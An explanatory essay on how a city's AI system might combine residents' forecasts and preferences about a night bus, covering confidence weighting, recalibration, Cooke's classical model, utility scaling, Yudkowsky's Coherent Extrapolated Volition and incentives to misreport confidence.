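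Weighting people's answers by their confidence sometimes makes no difference. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* (Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki, 2020), 119 Japanese students imagined a crash landing on the moon, ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival, and rated their confidence in each ranking. The researchers combined the rankings within groups of four or five and found that weighting them by confidence gave no advantage. Their simulations suggest that the groups were too small for the weights to help.

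### Who gains from confidence weights

Some groups are more overconfident than others, so overconfidence can favour particular groups as well as make the forecast worse. In *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) used a 2010 survey that asked about 3,000 American adults to estimate current and year-ahead unemployment and inflation rates, and to say how confident they were in each estimate. The researchers then removed the part of people's confidence that their accuracy could explain and treated the rest as overconfidence.

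This measure shows whether a person is surer than others who were equally accurate, which is the comparison that matters for weighting. It can't show that any particular person is overconfident. Because four questions give only a rough idea of what someone knows, some of the "overconfidence" may be real knowledge that the questions missed.

People who were more overconfident had more extreme political views and were more likely to vote. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence went with an increase of 12–28% of a standard deviation in extremeness. If overconfident people are also more likely to answer city consultations, they will be overrepresented before an AI system assigns any weights.

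Ortoleva and Snowberg offer an explanation that also bears on the problem of shared evidence. People hear many reports about the world and underestimate how closely the reports are related. If someone hears n equally reliable reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the information they contain is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. A resident who hears from ten neighbours that the night bus will fail, with ρ = 0.5, has the equivalent of 1.8 independent reports. If she believes that the neighbours all reached their views separately, she will think she has ten. Hearing from 100 neighbours would raise the true figure only to 1.98, but she would feel ten times as well informed as before. Someone can therefore become very sure of an extreme view by hearing much the same thing over and over.

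Men were about 0.45 standard deviations more overconfident than women in the survey. Overconfidence also rose with age, by about half a standard deviation over 40 years, but had no clear relation to education or income. A small gap in confidence can shift a lot of influence. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are each right 70% of the time, but the women state 70% confidence and the men state 80%. Weighting people by the log-odds of their stated confidence would give the men 62% of the total influence, although they are no more accurate.

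Cultural differences in how people express certainty would have the same effect. If people in one community say "90%" when people in another with the same evidence would say "75%", the first community gets twice the weight per person. We can't infer from the American survey how large such gaps are elsewhere, so a city should measure them among its own residents.

The groups that benefit from confidence weighting can also change over time. A companion paper, *Are conservatives overconfident?* (Ortoleva and Snowberg, 2015), found that American conservatives were more overconfident than liberals in recent election years, but that the two groups had been equally overconfident in 1980 and before. A confidence-weighted system might therefore have been politically neutral in 1980 and favoured conservatives thirty years later without any change to its formula.

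A fair correction has to give equally accurate people equal weight. Giving hesitant people extra weight would not do this, because it would shift influence from men to women and from old to young, again regardless of what anyone knows.

### Correcting each person's reports

Recalibration replaces the confidence a person states with the share of their similar claims that turned out right. If Ana has made 40 earlier forecasts at 90% confidence and 24 of them came true, the system should treat her 90% as 60%.

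This changes the forecast for the night bus. Ana's odds fall from 9 to 1 to only 1.5 to 1, so with the same assumptions as before (even starting odds and independent evidence) the Bayesian calculation becomes

1.5 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67

or a 40% chance of "yes". The answer is now "no", at 60%. A plain average also moves to "no", with a 47% chance of "yes". Ana now has exactly the same weight as Ben or Chloe, and she loses because there are two of them. The system reaches this result without giving anyone extra weight for being hesitant.

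The forecast depends on how large the correction is. Ben and Chloe's combined odds against the bus are 2.25 to 1, so Ana outweighs them if her claims of 90% are right more than 69% of the time. At 75%, the forecast would still be "yes". Even with 40 past forecasts, the standard error on her 60% accuracy rate is nearly eight percentage points, so the city can't be certain that her true rate is below 69%.

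Few residents will have made close to 40 forecasts. With less data, a system can start with one correction estimated from everyone's answers and gradually give more weight to each person's own record as it grows. The simplest correction multiplies everyone's log-odds by the same number. Halving them turns 90% into 75%, which matches the city's records in the earlier example, but it turns 60% into 55%, when such claims were right 58% of the time. Moussaïd and Yahosseini (2016), in *Can Simple Transmission Chains Foster Collective Intelligence in Binary-Choice Tasks?*, note that the relation between confidence and accuracy is often non-linear, so it is better to estimate a separate correction for each level of confidence when there is enough data.

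Applying the same correction to everyone doesn't remove differences between groups. If men say 80% where equally accurate women say 70%, the men will still get more weight after the correction. The city could correct men's and women's answers separately, but then a man and a woman who gave the same answer would get different weights because of their sex, and the correction would be wrong for cautious men and bold women. Correcting each person's answers using their own record avoids both problems.

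Koriat used a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Before comparing two people, he rescaled each person's confidence ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. The comparison then depends on how sure each person is relative to their own usual level. This removes habitual boldness, but it also removes the advantage of people who are surer on average because they know more. Koriat cites evidence that average confidence is only weakly related to knowledge, which suggests that this loss is often small. The method requires several answers from each person, so it wouldn't help a city that asks only about the night bus.

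It might seem possible to estimate people's accuracy from how often they agree with others. If two people make independent errors on yes/no questions, and one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, but with one who is right 60% of the time on only 54%. Agreement therefore contains some information about accuracy, and people seem to use it. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) reports an experiment in which volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. Even those who never learned the right answers came to trust accurate advisers more, apparently by noticing who agreed with them when they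 felt sure.

But judging people by agreement works only when their errors are independent. When the researchers made advisers share the volunteers' errors, trust became distorted, as expected. An AI system that rated residents by agreement would likewise rate a thousand people as accurate if they agreed because they had all read the same misleading article. To recalibrate, the system needs at least some questions whose answers it can check.

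### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts by their answers to test questions is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Researchers have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and the melting of ice sheets. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, called seed questions. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them.

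For the night bus, a seed question might be how many passengers an existing route carried last March. Each expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. Let N be the number of seed questions, pₖ the probability that interval k should have and sₖ the share of true values that actually fell in it. The calibration score C is

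C = the probability that χ²₃ is at least 2N × Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. In plain terms, C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

A second score, I, measures how informative the expert's answers are. For each question, let rₖ be the share of the whole plausible range that interval k takes up. Then

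I = the average over all questions of Σ pₖ log(pₖ/rₖ).

Narrow ranges give a high information score (I). An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if the expert's calibration score (C) reaches a minimum level, and zero otherwise. The analyst combines the experts' answers in a linear pool and sets the minimum at the level that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions, so that about two true values should fall outside each expert's 90% ranges. Four fall outside the first expert's ranges, split evenly between too high and too low, and the rest are split evenly between the middle intervals. That gives C = 0.62. Ten fall outside the second expert's ranges, split in the same way, which gives C = 0.00014, more than 4,000 times lower. The overconfident expert can't make up for this with narrower ranges. If the plausible range is 0 to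 1,000 passengers, answers of 200, 300 and 400 have an information score of 1.16. Halving the width, to 250, 300 and 350, raises the score only to 1.77.

The model therefore gives more weight to confident people, but only if their confidence has proved justified. One version calculates the information score separately for each question. Colson and Cooke point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) that experts can then lower their own weight on a question they know less about by giving a wider range.

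### Whether earned weights beat equal weights

Cooke's weights, unsurprisingly, nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the weights perform on other questions. Researchers usually can't check this directly because people consult experts about things that are hard to measure, so they set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

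The early results were mixed. Clemen removed one question at a time in 14 studies and found Cooke's weights ahead in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance-based weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, whose weight rises to four fifths. The pooled forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, when the analyst removes a head, the forecast gives that head only a 32% chance.

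Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and his weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in five million times.

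Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information, which Cooke's method is designed to maximise, because their ranges were much narrower. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so accepting the lower calibration score for narrower ranges seems reasonable for many purposes, but a city that mainly fears surprises might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

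*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compares a new way of combining experts' judgements with older ones on 45 earlier studies, using a score that rewards giving high probability to what happened. The new method had a 0.999 probability of being better than equal weights, but only a 0.66 probability of being better than Cooke's weights. This suggests that Cooke's weights also do well on a measure they were not designed to maximise.

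Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts might be due to luck. They randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have ranked in the top 5% of the reshuffled scores in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts really are better calibrated than others, although the researchers estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

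Real differences between experts help only if the analyst can measure them well enough, so this is weaker evidence against equal weights than they suggest. Weights based on a handful of questions can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, the researchers calculated weights from every possible set of 13. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight on at least one set, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it depending on the questions included.

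Calleo adds another reason for caution, which is that Cooke's formula treats the seed questions as independent when they are often closely related, such as questions about the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. One unexpected event can then make a well-calibrated expert wrong on many of them. In three studies with 18 to 21 seed questions each, Calleo estimates that the questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the earlier example were equivalent to only 11 independent ones, the overconfident expert's score would rise from 0.00014 to about 0.01. Related questions also weaken the evidence from splitting them at random, since an expert who foresaw the unexpected event will do well in both parts. In Calleo's simulations, however, the harsher scores did not make the combined forecasts worse, because most of the experts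 who lost weight were badly calibrated.

Earned weights probably help most when some people in a group are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports this pattern for groups of language models. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

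The full method is hard to use in a public consultation, even though many participants will be unreliable forecasters. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it "fairly demanding", and Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts in the hope that enough will reply. A city could reasonably use the method with ten transport specialists, but it could ask thousands of residents only two or three seed questions each, far too few to weight them individually. Their combined answers would still show how often residents who say "90%" are right, and the city could adjust everyone's stated confidence to match.

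## Certainty and strength of preference

A city can check residents' forecasts against known answers, but it can't check how much they want a night bus this way, so the accuracy argument for trusting confident people doesn't apply to preferences. The log-odds formula treats every answer as evidence about one shared fact, such as whether the bus will cover its costs, and people who disagree about that can't both be right. But if Ana wants the bus and Ben doesn't, they can both be right, so Ana's certainty is no evidence against what Ben wants.

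The argument might still work if one option is best for the whole city and each resident's wish is a rough estimate of which one. That assumption suits some choices, such as which of two timetables will get everybody home sooner, but it works badly when people's interests conflict. For example, a nurse who finishes work at two in the morning would count as a poor judge of the common good just because her hours are unusual.

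Confident people might still deserve more influence if they also had more at stake. But a car owner can be completely certain of a very mild preference, so a system meant to favour people with more at stake has to measure the stakes directly.

### An intense minority and a mild majority

Suppose 40 residents need a bus route to get home from work, while 60 would slightly prefer the city to spend the money on something else. A majority vote would cancel the route. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority hardly cares and a large minority cares a great deal. According to Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, he saw no realistic remedy, partly because it is hard to observe how strongly people feel and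 to decide when to make an exception to majority rule.

*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with a domestic example of the problem. Two couples have finished dinner and must choose between bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio and conversation. Three of the four people don't much mind which they do. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to sit and talk. Some theorists would say he should get his way because that is fairer and makes a quarrel less likely.

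Kendall and Carey don't think that preferences should win on intensity alone. They care more about cooperation, and warn that a political system defeats its own purposes if it fails to secure as much cooperation as it could. This gives a government a sensible reason to consider strong feelings, but no reason to consider those of people who would suffer badly and never make trouble.

The utilitarian argument covers those people too, because it adds up what everyone gains and loses. If each of the 60 gains 1 from cancelling the bus and each of the 40 residents loses 5, the total gain is 60 and the total loss is 200, so the bus should run. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, take a starker example from the economist David Pearce, in which hardly anyone would let the majority decide. Four of five children would rather have 1,001 toys each than 1,000, but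 the fifth has a fatal illness and will be cured only if the others get 1,000.

A theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives the utilitarian view some formal support. Suppose that each resident's preferences and the city's ranking satisfy the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and that the city prefers an option whenever every resident does. The city must then rank the options by a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, which are numbers that represent how each resident ranks the options and gambles between them. Peitler and Schlag point out that the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

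In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. In the simplest version, each person's number of votes on a pair of options equals the difference that the choice makes to their interests. The 40 residents then have 200 votes between them and the 60 have 60. If people vote in their own interests, the result always agrees with the utilitarian sum. There also can't be a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each option has a single utilitarian total. Their theorem is more general and allows a gain to count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

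On this view, a stake is an effect on someone's interests, and feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power. The city could estimate the nurse's stake from her working hours and the length of her walk home without asking how strongly she feels. This makes stakes harder to exaggerate, but somebody still has to decide which interests count.

### Objections to counting strength

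According to *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, political theorists widely take equal weight for each person's opinion to be democracy's defining feature. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people's interests get equal consideration only if everyone has equal power over the matters they share. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this is true when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, but that otherwise equal votes let people with little at stake overrule people with a lot. They note that we already accept unequal power when we let towns run their own affairs.

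The example of towns supports their case less than it seems to. A town boundary is a crude measure of stakes, but everyone inside it has one vote. An AI system that told a resident her view counted for a fifth of her neighbour's would be asking her to accept unequal weight among residents, which town voting does not require.

Comparing utilities between people is also difficult. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, they still represent the same preferences, but he has ten times the influence on the sum. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, describe a broad consensus that nobody can compare utilities between people without making outside value judgements. They look for a common unit, a change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility. An extra euro would work if each person valued every euro equally, but choosing that unit also means deciding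 that a euro matters as much to a rich resident as to a poor one.

Caradonna and Raines show that several well-known ways of combining preferences are all sums in a common unit and differ only in which unit they use. They don't claim that any of these units measures how happy people feel. So a city has to choose a unit and defend that choice, because more data alone can't show which one is right.

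A third objection is that counting strength rewards people for being hard to please. In *Why Preference Satisfaction Cannot Ground an Egalitarian Theory of Justice*, Schaller points out that some preferences are insatiable and that others are sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they can't have. He is writing about who should get what, but the point applies equally to influence. A cleaner who has walked home for 20 years may rate their desire for the night bus at 3 out of 10, while someone used to taxis finds the same walk unbearable and rates theirs at 9. Looking at stakes instead of feelings would help the cleaner, but it would also mean telling people that they want something more or less than they say they do.

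### Two ways to put people on a common scale

Range scaling sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to the same maximum, such as 10. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this stops anyone from overshadowing the others by reporting enormous utilities. Variance scaling instead divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's ratings have the same variance.

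These methods can pick different winners. Suppose a city is choosing between four bus routes, and six nurses and ten students rate them. The nurses care only whether the bus stops at the hospital, which it does on routes A and B. The students want route C, which stops at their campus. Routes B and D stop near the campus, and A goes nowhere near it.

| Route | Each nurse | Each student | Total, range scaling | Total, variance scaling |
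|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 60 | 12.0 |
| B | 10 | 5 | **110** | 26.1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 100 | **28.3** |
| D | 0 | 5 | 50 | 14.1 |

Everyone already uses the full range from 0 to 10, so range scaling changes nothing and B wins. But the nurses' ratings are all at the extremes and have a standard deviation of 5, compared with 3.54 for the students' ratings. Dividing the ratings by these standard deviations makes each point on a student's scale worth 41% more than a point on a nurse's, so C wins.

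Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively prefer variance scaling, which adjusts everyone's ratings to have the same variance, because they think it gives everyone "equal say". Someone who rates all options the same has no influence on the choice, and the further a person's ratings are from such a flat list, the more influence they have. If we treat the ratings as coordinates and measure this distance in a straight line, equal influence means equal variance. Measuring distance by the largest gap on any single option leads to range scaling instead. Their other argument, based on voting power, also leads to variance scaling if one counts how much a person gains from swinging the decision as well as how likely they are to swing it.

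A weakness of variance scaling is that its result depends on how the planners divide up the options. Suppose they list three versions of route A and three of route C, differing only in small details that nobody cares about. The nurses' standard deviation stays at 5, but the students' rises to 4.33, and B now beats C by 23.5 to 23.1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five methods and finds that only range scaling is unaffected by such duplicates. But with range scaling, adding one dreadful option to the list can shrink the differences between all the others.

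With only two options, both methods reduce to a majority vote, because each person's preferred option gets the maximum score and the other gets the minimum, however little they care. In Pearce's example, the fifth child would be left to die. Peitler and Schlag solve this by including outcomes that are possible but not currently available, in which one of the other children dies and the rest get 1,001 toys. On this wider scale, losing one toy barely lowers a child's score, while dying lowers it by the full range, so curing the fifth child wins.

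Some axioms support scaling preferences over the current options, and others support scaling over everything possible in a given setting. For a yes-or-no decision about a night bus, only the wider scale measures strength of preference. A city could ask residents to rate the bus alongside street lighting, clinic hours and other services. If losing the clinic would lower someone's rating by 10 points and losing the bus would lower it by 1, the bus matters little to them. Storable votes and quadratic voting allow the same comparison by giving people a limited supply of votes to use across several issues.

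Both methods assume honest ratings and divide influence in a way that people might accept as fair, but they don't measure how much a nurse really gains compared with a student.

### When people are unsure what they want

Preference certainty needs separate treatment. Suppose the city has settled on a common scale, and the nurse thinks that the bus has an even chance of making her life better by 10, because it spares her the walk home, or worse by 8, because it wakes her baby. Her expected gain is

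0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

Someone who is certain to gain 10 therefore adds ten times as much to the total. The nurse already adds little to the total because her possible gain and loss nearly cancel out, so the city doesn't need a special rule for uncertain people.

A further discount would count her doubt twice. Suppose there are ten such nurses, and nine car owners who are each certain to lose 1 because the bus raises their taxes. The total is 10 − 9 = 1, so the bus should run. If the system halves the nurses' influence because they are unsure, the total becomes 5 − 9 = −4, and the city cancels the bus. But on average five nurses would gain 10 each and five would lose 8 each, for a combined gain of 10. That exceeds the car owners' combined loss of 9, so the discount leaves the city worse off on average.

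One argument for a discount is that unsure people's answers are unreliable. If the nurse says "+1" but might say "+5" tomorrow, the system shouldn't take her figure too literally. Statisticians usually adjust an unreliable answer towards the average for similar people. If nurses on late shifts typically gain 6, her estimate should move up from 1, which gives her more influence. Moving it towards zero makes sense only if people like her typically gain nothing. In any case, Lee and Coricelli found only a weak link between how sure people felt about a snack and how consistently they rated it.

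Caution is another possible reason. A city might want to avoid doing serious harm to anyone, even when the benefits are equally large. It could then count losses at one and a half times their size, so that the nurse's expected gain of 1 becomes 5 − 6 = −1. This may be a reasonable policy, but it turns her from a mild supporter into a mild opponent rather than giving her preference less weight because she is unsure. It would apply in the same way to a group with no uncertainty, in which five nurses were certain to gain 10 and five were certain to lose 8.

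Many doubts about preferences are really doubts about facts. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives a rule from a set of axioms that averages people's beliefs and separately adds up their range-scaled utilities. If the nurse knows how she feels about being woken but not how loud the bus will be, the system can use the best available forecast of the noise in place of her guess. If that forecast puts the chance of waking the baby at 20%, her expected gain rises to

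0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4.

She now has more than six times as much influence, although the system has not changed how it weights her.

### More questions instead of more weight

The best reason to pay attention to uncertain people is that what they learn may change the decision. Suppose that if the bus ran, the nurse would be equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8, and everyone else would lose a total of 2. Her expected gain is 1, which brings the expected total to −1, so the city should cancel the bus if it has to decide now. But suppose the city first helps her find out how the bus would affect her, perhaps with a trial run past her window. If she would gain 10, the total is 8 and the bus should run. If she would lose 8, the city cancels it and nobody gains or loses anything. Finding out first is therefore worth 4 on average, minus the burden of the inquiry.

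If the system instead tripled her weight, her expected gain would count as 3, the total would be +1, and the city would run the bus without having learned anything. On average, this would leave residents worse off by 1. Once she has found out, she still needs no extra weight, because she reports +10 or −8 and the system counts that like anyone else's answer.

The value of asking the nurse also depends on the other residents. If they gained a total of 20 from the bus, nothing the nurse could learn would stop it from running, so a system with limited time should ask somebody else. It should also spend little time on people who are unsure but would gain or lose almost nothing. It should start with uncertain people who have a lot at stake, in decisions close enough for their answers to change the outcome.

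Doubts that many people share deserve the most attention. Suppose 100 nurses each have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8. If the outcome depends on something different for each nurse, their gains and losses will largely cancel out, and their total will probably be within 90 of the expected 100. If the outcome depends on how noisy the engines are, their total will be either +1,000 or −800, and one test could show which.

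Inquiry can also help people choose between several options. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* considers an agent that has no idea what it wants and so can do no better than choose at random. Learning its preferences is worth the difference between the value of its best option and the average value of all its options. Suppose a newcomer knows that one of four routes would be worth 10 to her and the others 2 each, but not which is which. A random choice gives her 4 on average, so finding out which route is best for her is worth 6.

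Waiting makes the most sense when a decision would be hard to undo. A city can cancel a bus route after three months, and running it may be the easiest way for people to find out whether they like it. Before selling a park to build a depot, the city should find out what people want. But the workers who need the bus must keep walking home while the city waits, and anyone who prefers things as they are could claim to be unsure to prolong the delay. The city should therefore decide beforehand what it is trying to learn and when it will stop waiting.

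### Moral judgements

Suppose a younger resident strongly objects to cutting a daytime route that older people use. To treat her objection as a factual claim, the city would need evidence that her moral judgements are usually right, which it doesn't have. Counting it alongside other residents' preferences would give her more influence the more strongly she felt, even if the cut didn't affect her own life.

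In discussing whether a society should try to make people equally successful in getting what they prefer, Dworkin's *What is Equality?* (1981) gives several reasons not to treat moral and political convictions as personal wants. If political preferences counted, a bigot who hated to see black people treated as equals would be owed extra goods as compensation for his disappointment. Dworkin argues that the problem goes beyond repugnant views. He imagines a man, Charles, who cares about little except preventing extinctions and is devastated when a useful dam wipes out the snail darter, a small fish. Dworkin thinks Charles has a right to an equal vote and an equal chance to make his case, but doesn't think equality entitles him to vast compensation for caring so much.

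Counting preferences that come from kind motives can also be unfair. If many people feel particular sympathy for orphans and the system counts those feelings, orphans get more help at the expense of other disadvantaged groups. In the bus case, the older residents' own losses should count, but adding other people's sympathy would count those losses again and disadvantage less popular groups. The decision-makers should receive the younger resident's objection as an argument, with her reasons. The drawback is that no formula can then weigh it, so somebody has to judge whether she is right.

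If a system does put moral views on a scale, range scaling gives a lot of influence to people who see every option as either acceptable or forbidden. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show this with a woman called Sophie, who is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. On the utilitarian theory, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. Range scaling makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the worst outcome is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Variance scaling reduces the influence of all-or-nothing views but doesn't remove it.

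Moral doubt needs no extra discount either. If a resident thinks there is a 60% chance that the cut is a serious wrong, which she rates at −10, and a 40% chance that it is harmless, her expected rating is −6, which already reflects her doubt. Finding out what she is unsure about would be more useful. She may not know how many people use the daytime route, which the city can tell her. Or she may be unsure what the city owes those people, and might want to hear from them first.

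### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A well-known proposal for advanced AI treats both the strength and the certainty of people's wishes as relevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what a very powerful AI should aim for if its builders could give it any goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggests that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

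In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred may be completely certain that he wants box A, but giving it to him wouldn't help him. His stated preference is based on a factual mistake, which the AI should correct before working out what he wants.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways a wish can be unclear. Spread means the AI can't predict what a person would want. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. The nurse's wishes have spread because nobody knows yet whether she will be glad of the bus or regret it. They would be muddled if she would be unhappy with whatever the city decided. An expected-utility calculation handles spread well, but it needs a fixed ranking of the options, which a person doesn't have if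 their ranking depends on which option they get.

Strength and clarity both matter when people disagree. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Each person in the minority would then need to count at least six times as much as each person in the majority. He gives no formula for this weighting and no way to compare strength of preference between people, and he calls his measures of unclear wishes ad hoc. He also gives more weight to wishes that people hold with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, which invites the objection about demanding tastes.

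In Yudkowsky's scheme, spread and muddle weaken "do this" faster than they weaken "don't do that", and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines that the AI extrapolates our wishes very far and finds an 80% chance that our future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand now. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. A system that applied this rule to city planning would be biased towards leaving things as they are. That bias is reasonable for a decision as permanent as selling a park, but less so for a new bus route that the city can cancel.

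Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open when humanity's future choices are still unsettled. If spread (unpredictability) and muddle (inconsistency) become too great, he thinks a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. This resembles the case for inquiry, except that a city's AI system can ask the people who are unsure.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of the proposal while still writing it. He came to worry that requiring broad agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one, so he demoted the rules on coherence and influence to optional features of a pleasant future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later restated the main idea as doing what most people would want if they knew what the AI knows and had considered all the arguments, as far as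 they would want the same things. Even then, they might not agree on much. One commenter in the forum discussion *CEV* argues that agreement becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates people's wishes, and suggests combining people's current wishes before extrapolating them.

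## Why costless confidence reports invite misreporting

A city's AI system has to ask people what they want, unlike the AI Yudkowsky imagines, which can work it out. The system usually collects costless reports, which the speaker neither pays for nor is later scored on. If a costless report of confidence sets a person's weight, people have a reason to state whatever confidence earns the most weight, however sure they are.

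### Why everyone ends up giving the same answer

Suppose the city has decided to run the night bus and asks how many buses there should be each night. Ana wants six, Ben wants one and Chloe wants two. Each also ticks "unsure", "fairly sure" or "certain", and the system takes a weighted average in which these answers count for 1, 2 and 3. If Ana is fairly sure and the other two are unsure, honest answers give

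(2 × 6 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ 4 = 3.75 buses.

Ben thinks that is far too many. If he ticks "certain", the result falls to 2.8. If Chloe does the same, it falls to 2.6. If Ana then ticks "certain" too, it goes back up to 3, the plain average of 6, 1 and 2. At that point, nobody can gain by changing their answer.

The same thing happens with any number of people. Let x be the result one person wants, c the number that their stated confidence earns them, A the weighted average of what everyone else wants, and C the total of everyone else's numbers. Then

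result = A + c/(c + C) × (x − A).

The fraction c/(c + C) lies between 0 and 1 and grows as c grows, so raising c moves the result from A towards x but never past it. Anyone who wants the result as close to x as possible should therefore get the largest c they can, whatever the others have said. Only people who already agree with the result have nothing to gain by raising c.

Everyone has an incentive to claim to be certain if the system gives more weight to confident people, and to claim to be unsure if it gives more weight to hesitant people. If "unsure" now counts for 3 and "certain" for 1, honest answers give 2.6 buses, but Ana can raise this to 3 by pretending to be unsure. Under either rule, everyone ends up ticking the same box and getting equal weight, so the system learns nothing about who is sure.

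This argument assumes that people understand the rule, that they state honestly how many buses they want, and that nothing the others know would change their minds. It also assumes that each person's weight depends only on the confidence they claim and has an upper limit. Without a limit, people could always gain by claiming a little more confidence. Capping the confidence people can claim stops this, but then everyone has a reason to claim the maximum.

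Some people will answer honestly anyway, which can be worse than if everyone exaggerated, because the rule then shifts influence from honest people to dishonest ones. With log-odds weights and a cap of 99%, a resident who truthfully says "60%" gets about one eleventh of the weight of an equally unsure neighbour who says "99%".

### How Ben can stop the bus

In the forecast about the night bus's costs, a single number gives both a person's answer and their confidence. Honest answers led to odds of 4 to 1 that the bus would cover its costs. Suppose Ben dislikes the idea of the bus and expects the city to drop it if the forecast is "no". Without his answer, Ana's 9 to 1 and Chloe's 1.5 to 1 against leave odds of 6 to 1 for "yes". Ben can turn the forecast to "no" by claiming odds of more than 6 to 1 against, which means any confidence above six-sevenths, or about 86%. If he says 90%, the chance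 of "yes" falls from 80% to 40%. (If the system averaged the three probabilities instead, anything above 80% would be enough.)

If Ben wants a "no" regardless of what Ana and Chloe know, claiming the highest confidence allowed can only help him, so he doesn't need to work any of this out.

If Ana wants the bus, she can exaggerate too, and beat Ben's 90% by claiming more than 93%. Once all three claim 99%, the odds of "yes" are 99 ÷ 99 ÷ 99, or 1 to 99, and the forecast is a 99% chance of "no". Because the weights are equal, this is a two-to-one majority vote, but the system presents it as near certainty. Ben and Chloe each privately thought "no" was only 60% likely. A city that planned its budget around the 99% would make a much worse mistake than one that counted the votes.

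### Exaggerating what you want

Fixing everyone's weight in advance removes the reason to misstate confidence, but people can still misstate what they want. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study a vote in which each person names a number between 0 and 1 and the result is a weighted average. Suppose a person with weight w wants the result to be b, and the others' votes contribute S to it. The person's best vote is

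(b − S)/w,

or the nearest allowed number if this falls below 0 or above 1. When one person's weight is small, the formula usually gives 0 or 1.

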